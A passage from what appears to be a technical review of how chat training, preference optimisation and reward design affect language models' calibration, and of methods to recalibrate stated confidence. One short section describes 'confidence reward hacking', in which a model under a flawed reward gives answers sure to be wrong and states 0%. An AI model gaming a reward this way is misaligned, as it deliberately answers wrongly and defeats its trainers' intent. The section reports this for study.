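On average, chat training raised the ECE by 0.131 and the template added 0.027. Accuracy rose at both steps, by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points. Training is clearly the main cause of the higher ECE, and the template's small effect may be partly due to wording, since the two prompts introduce the question differently.

The paper describes these ECEs as covering all four options, but they look like scores for the chosen letter alone. Gemma 3 4B with the template was right 58.1% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, the average squared error over all four options cannot exceed about 0.355 if their probabilities add up to no more than 1. A model with the same accuracy that always gave its chosen letter a probability of 1 would have a Brier score of 0.419 on that letter, very close to the published 0.416.

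If this reading is right, a model that was always fully certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so comparing the two shows roughly how close each chat model is to total certainty. Gemma 3 4B has an ECE of 0.421 and an error rate of 0.419, and the ECEs of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 4B are also close to their error rates. The two Llama models have ECEs only a little over half their error rates. Chat training harmed calibration in all six models, but how much seems to depend heavily on the developer's methods.

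### Rating each option separately

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how confident the model was in it. They used P(True), percentages from 0 to 100, and seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1. For the percentages, they computed the model's probability of giving each whole number, corrected it for how likely the model was to give that number without seeing any question, and took the number with the highest result. The models did not write the percentages freely, so a user who reads an ordinary reply might see a different one.

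| Average ECE over six models | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Chat model, no template | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Chat model, template, answer in the model's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat model, template, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

For chat models with the template and the answer in the model's own turn, the ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 for percentages and from 0.11 to 0.65 for P(True). P(True) was better calibrated in all six models, though only slightly in Gemma 3 4B (0.65 against 0.71). Chat training again worsened every model's calibration on both measures. The template lowered the ECE of P(True) in three models and raised it in the other three.

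The probabilities of the four letters add up to at most 100%, but the four separate ratings for one question added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. The calibration errors here therefore can't be compared directly with those of the first experiment, and they don't show that asking a model triples its calibration error.

When a model rates all four options, only 25% of the rated answers are right, however good the model is. If a model answers 73% of the questions correctly and always states 90%, its ECE is 0.17 on its chosen answers and 0.65 on all four options. A person who knew nothing and gave every option 25% would have an ECE of 0 on this test and a Brier score of 0.1875. None of the six chat models with the template had a Brier score as low as that with percentages. With P(True), only Llama 3.1 70B did, at 0.1825.

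P(True) and percentages can still be compared fairly because both cover the same options. But P(True) differs from an ordinary classifier's label scores, because the classifier has to divide its probability among the labels.

### The same answer in the user's turn

The last row of the table comes from a test of whether models are more confident in an answer because it appears to be their own. The question and answer stayed the same, but the answer appeared in either the model's turn or the user's. When it was in the model's turn, average confidence was higher by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. The ECE was higher by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261, respectively.

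Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. That would be a poor inference here, because the researchers had put all four letters in the model's turn, including three that it would usually not have chosen. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, should have had the opposite effect and made them more confident in the user's answers.

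The effect also appeared when the answers were not letters, on arithmetic problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options, though on arithmetic it nearly vanished for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. On MMLU, the ECE of GPT-5.2, a commercial model, was 0.077 to 0.113 higher for answers in its own turn. For percentages and phrases, the prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer was not the only difference.

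Moving the answer to the user's turn is an attractive remedy because it is free and needs no retraining. On the MMLU test, however, almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved the ECE, because the ratings were so far above 25%. The study gives no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the change helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Why training concentrates the probabilities

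Preference training uses pairs of better and worse replies. If 70% of people would prefer the first reply in a pair, a calibrated model would give it 70% of the pair's total probability. But a pair usually has only one preference label, and in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the other. As a result, the model may end up giving the first reply 99%.

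This is called preference collapse. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that it carries over to exam questions, so that the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. They tested four open models after preference training, with label scores normalised over the four letters. The ECEs ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. Further training on 3,000 exam questions, with log loss on the correct letter, reduced the ECE to between 0.024 and 0.065 and slightly raised accuracy in all four models. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to between 0.060 and 0.113. These results fit the explanation but do not test it, because training on the correct letters might reduce overconfidence from any cause.

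*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) better isolates the effect of the training method by comparing versions of Qwen3-4B trained in different ways on identical data. For classification tasks, the preferred reply in each DPO pair was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label, so the pairs did not reflect disagreement between human judges. Supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss on the correct label, gave well-calibrated confidence. DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

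Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often used to train models to reason, also concentrates probability on one answer. A program checks the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the evidence in a question gives A a 0.7 probability of being right and B 0.3. A model that always answers A earns 0.7 on average, while one that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The average reward is therefore highest when the model always answers A, whereas average log loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of exactly 0.7.

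*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states a stronger version as a theorem: without a term that rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is slightly too strong, since a model that splits its probability among several correct responses gets the same reward. The difference hardly matters for lettered questions, because only one letter is right. In their experiment, Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a widely used form of this training), and its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

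Supervised fine-tuning can also do harm. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) finds that the probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model became more concentrated at every stage of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and training on verifiable rewards. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on instructions can damage calibration, and that label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct answer slightly below 1, reduces the damage. The results probably differ from those of other studies because of the training data. Log loss rewards accurate probabilities on the training examples, so fine-tuning on general instructions does not directly reward them on medical exams.

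Reinforcement learning does not have to produce overconfidence either. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability of a result in a gene experiment and rewarded it with the log-likelihood of the actual result. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29, while two other common algorithms gave about 0.04. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, and removing this step lowered its ECE to 0.036.

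### Adding a calibration term to reward training

In a study at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the accuracy that comes from training with rewards without the overconfidence. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, they trained three Qwen3 models on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and separately on 500 messages that OpenAI had labelled for moderation. They measured confidence as the probability of the final label, such as "B" or "Unsafe". With GRPO, the models wrote their reasoning before the label, while supervised fine-tuning taught them to give the label immediately.

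| ECE for Qwen3 1.7B / 4B / 8B | CommonsenseQA | Moderation, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.299 / 0.210 / 0.168 | 0.162 / 0.243 / 0.173 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.074 / 0.088 / 0.060 | 0.035 / 0.053 / 0.039 |
| GRPO | 0.244 / 0.170 / 0.148 | 0.122 / 0.110 / 0.107 |
| GRPO with calibration term | 0.160 / 0.129 / 0.106 | 0.087 / 0.071 / 0.071 |

The models in the first row are Qwen's released chat models, so they were already overconfident. GRPO made them about 3 percentage points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did, averaged over these tests and two others. It also lowered the ECE, but mainly because the models made fewer errors, and most answers still had a confidence near 1.

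To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues had the original models answer each training question 64 times. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the answers, the final label had a probability above 0.99, so there were hardly any answers with a lower probability for the training to reinforce. They then replaced the model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question that led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in at least 92% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the label's probability mostly reflects which label the reasoning points to, and is little evidence of whether the reasoning is sound. Anyone who measures a label's probability after the model has reasoned should expect the same problem.

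The proposed remedy still uses the reward to train the reasoning, but trains the label's probability with a log-loss term. The target is 1 for the label the model gave if it is right, and an equal share for every label if it is wrong, such as 0.5 each for "Safe" and "Unsafe". The target for the given label never falls below an equal share, because otherwise the model might give a label that contradicts its reasoning.

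This choice of targets leaves some overconfidence even if the training works perfectly. If an answer is right with probability q and there are K labels, the average target for the chosen label is

```
target = q + (1 − q) / K
```

With two labels, an answer that is right 80% of the time has an average target of 0.9. The two larger models were about 89% accurate on moderation. At that accuracy, the formula predicts overconfidence of 0.05 to 0.06, not far below their measured ECE of 0.071.

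The calibration term kept accuracy close to that of plain GRPO in most tests, though Qwen3 4B lost 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA. It also improved the ranking of answers on both of the study's moderation sets for all three models. For the smallest model on OpenAI's messages, the term raised AUROC from 0.567 with plain GRPO to 0.779, about the same as the 0.780 from supervised fine-tuning. All these results may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best version of each model by its test-set performance.

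Recalibration on labelled examples closes much of the gap with less effort. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the plain GRPO models on moderation to between 0.041 and 0.049, while the models trained with the extra term had an ECE between 0.028 and 0.038 after the same step. On XSTest, a set of prompts that look unsafe but often are not, the extra term still helped the two smaller models after isotonic regression, but the 8B model did better without it (0.016 against 0.035).

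### Recalibrating without labels

Fitting a chat model's temperature to the label scores of its base model needs no labelled examples, but it works badly where the two models give the highest probability to different answers. Suppose the chat model gives A a probability of 0.98 and B 0.02, while the base model gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. Raising the temperature can lower 0.98 towards 0.5 but never below it, so the chat model comes closest to the base model at an infinite temperature. If there are enough questions like this, the fitted temperature will be far too high.

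An earlier method called DACA simply leaves these questions out. For Luo and colleagues, that discards too much, since the typical chat model disagreed with its base model on 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exams, and on 46.7% in MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. Their method, SupportCal, keeps the questions but gives them less weight:

```
weight = (base model's support) × (average support of other base models)
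support = probability of the chat model's answer / probability of the top answer
```

In the example, the base model's support for A is 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. If the support from other base models averages 0.5, the question has a weight of 0.21. A question on which the chat model and its base model agree has a weight of 1. SupportCal then fits a single temperature to all the questions.

Luo and colleagues tested 12 chat models on MedMCQA and seven on MathQA, fitting the temperature on 30% of the questions and measuring ECE on the rest. Their baselines included stated confidence, so their study compares the two kinds of probability more directly than the one on MMLU.

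| Average ECE | MedMCQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.383 | 0.522 |
| Stated confidence, five replies combined | 0.297 | 0.413 |
| Label score, uncorrected | 0.319 | 0.264 |
| Label score, averaged over different orders of the options | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| Label score, DACA | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Label score, SupportCal | 0.051 | 0.057 |

The uncorrected label score had a lower ECE than a single stated confidence in 18 of the 19 cases. In the other case, Qwen2.5-14B on MedMCQA, the stated confidence had the lower ECE by about 0.01. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt for stated confidence also asked for a new answer, which could differ from the letter with the highest label score. The researchers also did not recalibrate the stated numbers, so the last two rows show the effect of correction on label scores but not whether stated confidence would have improved as much.

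SupportCal is limited as a classification tool because it needs the base model's probabilities, which companies seldom offer for their commercial chat models. It also did much worse on tweets labelled by sentiment, where its ECE still averaged 0.151 over six models, compared with 0.166 for DACA.

Studies of written answers disagree about how useful base models are for estimating a chat model's confidence. *BaseCal* (2026) uses a base model to score a chat model's answers, and reports better calibration than other label-free methods in 29 of 30 comparisons. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested base-model scores on five Qwen3 reasoning models and found that they did poorly compared with agreement among repeated answers. Reasoning may explain the difference, since a base model scoring a finished chain of reasoning has the same problem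 as the models in the Amazon study.

Calibrating a model without labelled examples from the task itself still usually gives worse results. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted temperatures for four chat models and tested them on a mixture of exam questions. The ECEs were between 0.022 and 0.059 when the temperatures were fitted on questions from the same mixture, and between 0.061 and 0.274 when they were fitted on general instruction data. The temperatures fitted on instruction data made calibration worse for two of the models, including a Llama 3.1 model whose ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251.

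## Why chat models state confidence that is too high

Most of the stated confidences so far came from small open models or chat models from 2023. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the newer models state fairly accurate confidences, while others are still far too confident.

### Fifteen commercial models on 200 questions

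The test, ConfidenceBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions in four groups of 50. Spatial questions describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom, and ask where something ends up. Mathematics questions need several steps of exact calculation. Word-lookup questions ask for a specific word, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. Unknowable questions ask about details such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers keep the questions private so they don't end up in training data.

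The prompt requires a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, and defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times, and the main measure is the Brier score of the chosen answer. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models, the last five in this table, did worse than that.

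| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
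| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The random guesser is harder to beat than it seems, because it is wrong so often that stating 25% is safe. The last column, the accuracy term of the Brier score, is a fairer comparison. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stated somewhat useful numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as stating the same probability every time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all its numbers were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

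Overconfidence is not universal, since Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups. On the unknowable questions, the strong models tended to state 25% even though they guessed right much more often than that. The prompt may have contributed to this by giving 25 as the number for a guess.

The human volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. One person's score of 0.105 is too close to 0.103 to show that any model is better than people, but models have caught up. On an earlier version of *Confidence Bench*, with 100 questions and a different scoring rule, the human tester scored far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

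Results for later models come mainly from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Its leaderboard lists a calibration error based on the models' stated confidence. This measure differs slightly from ECE because it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. When the test came out, the models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%. After an update in September 2026, the most accurate model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The next had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%. The others in the top ten with a published calibration error had errors between 38% and 57%.

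The two models with the best Brier scores on ConfidenceBench did not do well here. An encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the figures for February 2026 as 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Part of the reason is that the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. A calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence gets about 100 of them wrong, and it would look very overconfident on a test made of only those 100. This effect should be weaker for models released after the questions were selected, but those models probably share some of the older models' mistakes.

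*A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (July 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It had too few questions to tell the largest models apart, though Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but only because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy.

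### What ordinary training rewards

When a base model trains on an exam question followed by its answer, it lowers its log loss by assigning accurate probabilities to the answer letters. Training doesn't check a percentage written in the text for accuracy in this way. If someone on a forum writes "I'm 90% sure it's Canberra", the model is trained to predict the token "90", whether or not Canberra is right. Log loss also doesn't depend on how close the predicted number is to the written one. If the model gives "90" a probability of 0.01, its loss on that token is the same whether it gave most of the remaining probability to "89" or to "10".

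*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes overconfidence to this lack of explicit training. The MMLU results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fit this explanation, because stated percentages were much worse calibrated than P(True) even in the base models they tested. But the lack of training explains only why the percentages are unreliable, not why they are usually too high.

Chat models may overstate their confidence because they imitate how people write. People tend to attach numbers like 90% or 95% to claims they believe, and they rarely write that they are 30% sure of something. Models' stated confidence follows a similar pattern. For example, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values on a set of film reviews, and that it stated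 95% more than half the time. The imitation explanation is still a conjecture. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models on texts in which people express confidence differently.

Imitation of ordinary text probably doesn't fully explain the overconfidence either, because post-training seems to raise stated confidence further. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models how confident they were that they could answer a question, without letting them answer it. The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence between 45% and 67%, depending on the dataset, while the chat versions stated about 88%. For Mistral-7B, stated confidence hardly differed between the two versions.

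### Reward models that prefer high numbers

In RLHF, a reward model learns from human preferences to rate replies, and the chat model then trains to get high ratings. If the reward model rates confident replies higher, the chat model will learn to sound confident. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this bias with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse reply. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to the end of one copy of a reply and a score of 0 to 3 to the end of another. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, even when the reply was the worse one for its prompt. When the better reply had the low confidence score and the worse reply had the high one, the reward models rated the worse reply higher much more often than they did without confidence scores.

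Leng and colleagues also compared two chat models with their versions from before preference training. On CommonsenseQA, the earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores from 0 to 10, while the chat models gave mostly high scores.

The reward model's bias towards high confidence scores does not directly explain the worse calibration. In the main experiments, the standard training prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so there were none to reward, yet calibration still got worse. Either the bias had an indirect effect, perhaps through a general preference for an assured tone, or something else made calibration worse.

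Their remedies do show that changing the reward changes the numbers. One trains the reward model further, on replies with random scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones. For Llama3-8B, this lowered the ECE on GSM8K by 0.064 compared with standard training, and accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each reward:

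```
adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of rewards) × (confidence − 0.5)
```

Here r is the reward for the reply without its confidence score. A reply that states 90% confidence gains another 1.6 points if its r is 2 points above average and loses 1.6 if its r is 2 points below. Neither remedy needs anyone to check the answers, but both treat a reply that people would like as if it were correct, so they can't teach a model to state low confidence in a popular wrong answer.

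### Separate internal directions for accuracy and confidence

A model may also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. For each token the model processes, every layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar had models answer each question 50 times, then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the share of right answers. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the models stated when asked to rate a question without solving it.

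In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. If the model computed its stated confidence from its estimate of accuracy, the two directions would probably be similar. But their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at a right angle, was below 0.04 in every layer.

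In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle. The finding therefore indicates that the two quantities are largely unrelated, not that they conflict. Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated predictions, because activations are correlated with one another. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, which were on average 76 to 80 degrees apart, about the same as random sets.

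Another method of finding the directions gave less consistent results. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The similarity between the two directions was as high as 0.26 when the model only had to rate a question, and as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to rate and solve the question. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asks for the rating before the solution. If the activations come from the end of the prompt, as they generally do in the study, the model had not yet written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem must have caused the change by itself.

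The researchers tested whether the confidence direction affects what a model writes by adding a multiple of it to the activations during generation, a technique known as steering. On MATH, a set of competition problems, steering one way raised the Llama model's average confidence from 45% to 86%, and steering the other way lowered it to 18%. Average confidence without steering is not very stable; for Llama on MMLU, it was 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in another.

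The last step combined the two directions. For each question, the accuracy probe estimated how likely the model was to be right, and isotonic regression corrected the estimate. Miao and Ungar then steered the model by the amount that would, on average, make it state the corrected estimate.

| ECE on MATH | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
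| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The comparison gives steering an advantage, because the probe and its correction were fitted to labelled answers, while the unsteered numbers were not corrected at all. The steered number is essentially the probe's estimate put into words. Anyone who can read the activations could use the probe without steering, which also needed 50 samples per question. The probe result matters more for explaining overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* supports it with results from another model, Gemma 3 4B, where a probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.805 and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on the same trivia questions.

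### Training the number with a proper scoring rule

If the information is already in the model, a suitable reward should be able to bring it out. ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, lets the model answer a question and then looks at the probabilities of the tokens "0" to "100" at the point where it writes its confidence. It normalises them over these 101 tokens, as one would for a label score, and computes an expected Brier score:

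```
loss = sum over i from 0 to 100 of q_i × (outcome − i/100)²
```

where q_i is the probability of stating i. Suppose the model is right on 70% of questions of a certain kind. If it always states 90, its average loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it always states 70, the loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest possible. Unlike log loss on ordinary text, this loss depends on whether the answer was right and on how far off the number was. Nobody has to supply a correct percentage for each question.

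Li and colleagues trained three chat models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Average over five datasets | ECE, before / after | AUROC, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 / 0.108 | 0.592 / 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 / 0.287 | 0.616 / 0.686 |
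| Ministral-8B | 0.439 / 0.188 | 0.522 / 0.681 |

The higher AUROC matters more than the lower ECE, because recalibration alone could have lowered the ECE. But accuracy fell in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 5.7 percentage points. The calibration also carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. For Llama, the ECE was 0.041 on HotpotQA but 0.196 on TruthfulQA. When Li and colleagues trained it on arithmetic problems instead, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231.

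ConfTuner also compares the trained Llama model with P(True) from the original model. The average ECE was 0.108 for ConfTuner and 0.343 for P(True), but the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.674 and 0.669. Training therefore made the stated confidence about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones as a probability already available from the original model's logits, and better calibrated. Fitting a temperature to P(True) might have closed much of the gap in ECE.

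The trained Llama model could also estimate how likely another model's answers were to be correct. Its confidence in GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. This is useful when a company sells access to a model but doesn't let customers train it this way.

A model can be well calibrated and still state confidences that contradict one another. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of reducing calibration error left these contradictions unchanged.

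### Reasoning models that rarely state low numbers

For reasoning models, researchers usually put calibration into the reward. One method, RLCR, gives each response a reward of

```
reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²
```

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one with 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% scores −0.01. A model that is right with probability p and states p as its confidence scores p² on average, so higher accuracy always raises its average score.

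Other rewards can encourage wrong answers. If the squared term counted double, a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 on average even if it stated 30% confidence. It could avoid the loss by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can happen on real datasets.

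Even a sound reward can correct only the confidence values that the model states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models, and fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. They also prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model states it. Other things being equal, a value stated 0.1% of the time gets one hundredth as much correction as a value stated 10% of the time. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's stated confidences were still concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

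Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers to that question and its own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the average target is still 0.6. Since 61% of the targets are 0 or 1, they draw equal numbers of responses for each target value so that the model trains on the whole range. The model learns to state confidence from all the responses it trains on, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

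| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics / general | AUROC, mathematics / general |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 / 0.469 | 0.719 / 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 / 0.515 | 0.732 / 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 / 0.255 | 0.799 / 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 / 0.312 | 0.824 / 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 / 0.182 | 0.863 / 0.713 |

All the training questions were mathematical, so the general questions show how well the result carries over. CalibSFT alone halved the ECE on the general questions but made the ranking worse. The model had apparently learned to state lower numbers without learning which general questions it was more likely to get wrong. Adding RLCR repaired the ranking. Four other calibration rewards also gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC after CalibSFT than without it, and accuracy rose slightly on average. Still, an ECE of 0.182 on general questions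 is too high to use the stated numbers as probabilities.

### A failed attempt on Gemma 3 4B

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows that such training can fail. The study was pre-registered, so its method and criteria for success were public before the test. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, the plan was to keep only the questions where the model's most frequent answer was correct.

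Fine-tuning on the filtered examples made the stated confidence worse. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and under the plan's rules the project should have stopped there. The filter caused the drop. On 85% of the questions, the model had been right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so removing the ones it got wrong left almost nothing but targets of 95%, and the model learned to write 95%.

A second attempt, outside the plan, used all 2,000 questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774, better than the 0.701 from the spread of the model's token probabilities. A control model with the same targets in random order scored 0.501, so practice with the format alone does not explain the gain.

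The numbers were still not calibrated. On 1,000 new questions, the model stated 5% for 494, of which it got 22.3% right, and 95% for 498, of which it got 77.1% right. This implies an ECE of about 0.18. Replacing the two stated numbers with 22% and 77% would remove most of that error, but it would not restore the model's accuracy, which had fallen from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers is unlikely to have caused the drop, because accuracy fell just as far in the first attempt, which left wrong answers out.

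## Content moderation with both scores taken on the same items

Most of the comparisons so far took label scores and stated confidence from different prompts, answers or questions. Safety-Flag, which Hu released in July 2026, allows a cleaner comparison in content moderation. A model decides whether to flag a text as unsafe, and both scores come from that same decision.

### The benchmark

Safety-Flag draws on seven existing collections. BeaverTails contains questions and a chat model's replies. Aegis and WildGuard contain users' requests, and some of those in WildGuard try to get around a model's safeguards. XSTest contains both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. ToxiChat contains conversations with offensive remarks, and ToxiGen contains statements about social groups that can be hostile without using a slur. Ethics contains short descriptions of actions that are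 either acceptable or wrong.

Hu took 198 to 200 items from each collection, about 1,400 in all, choosing them so that about half were harmful. Without this balance, a model could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

The correct answers come from the original collections, which define harm in different ways. As a check, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 of the items. Their agreement with the original labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.89 and 0.87. On the Aegis items it was only 0.68 and 0.61, so some of the errors there may reflect disagreement about the label.

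The prompt offers two options, (A) to flag the text and (B) to leave it alone, and asks for a letter and a confidence from 1 to 10. Hu calculates the label score from the model's probabilities for the two letters at the point where it gives its decision. With only two options, the score of the more likely letter is always at least 0.5. The other score is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Both scores follow the same prompt, so the changes of context that reversed some of Kim and Kang's comparisons can't favour one score over the other here.

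The six general models are open chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Hu ran the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, partly at reduced numerical precision and so leaves it out of the official ranking.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, label score | ECE, stated confidence | AURC, label score | AURC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.864 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
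| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.678 | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

### Better calibrated but worse at ranking

For every model, stated confidence has the lower ECE and the label score has the lower AURC. Both can be true because ECE depends on how high the scores are, while AURC, for a given set of answers, depends only on how the scores rank them.

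The label scores are much too high. Hu reports an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74% across the six models. The caption describes the 94% as stated confidence, but it must be the label score. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, and the ECE of stated confidence averages 0.112, so average stated confidence was at most about 85%.

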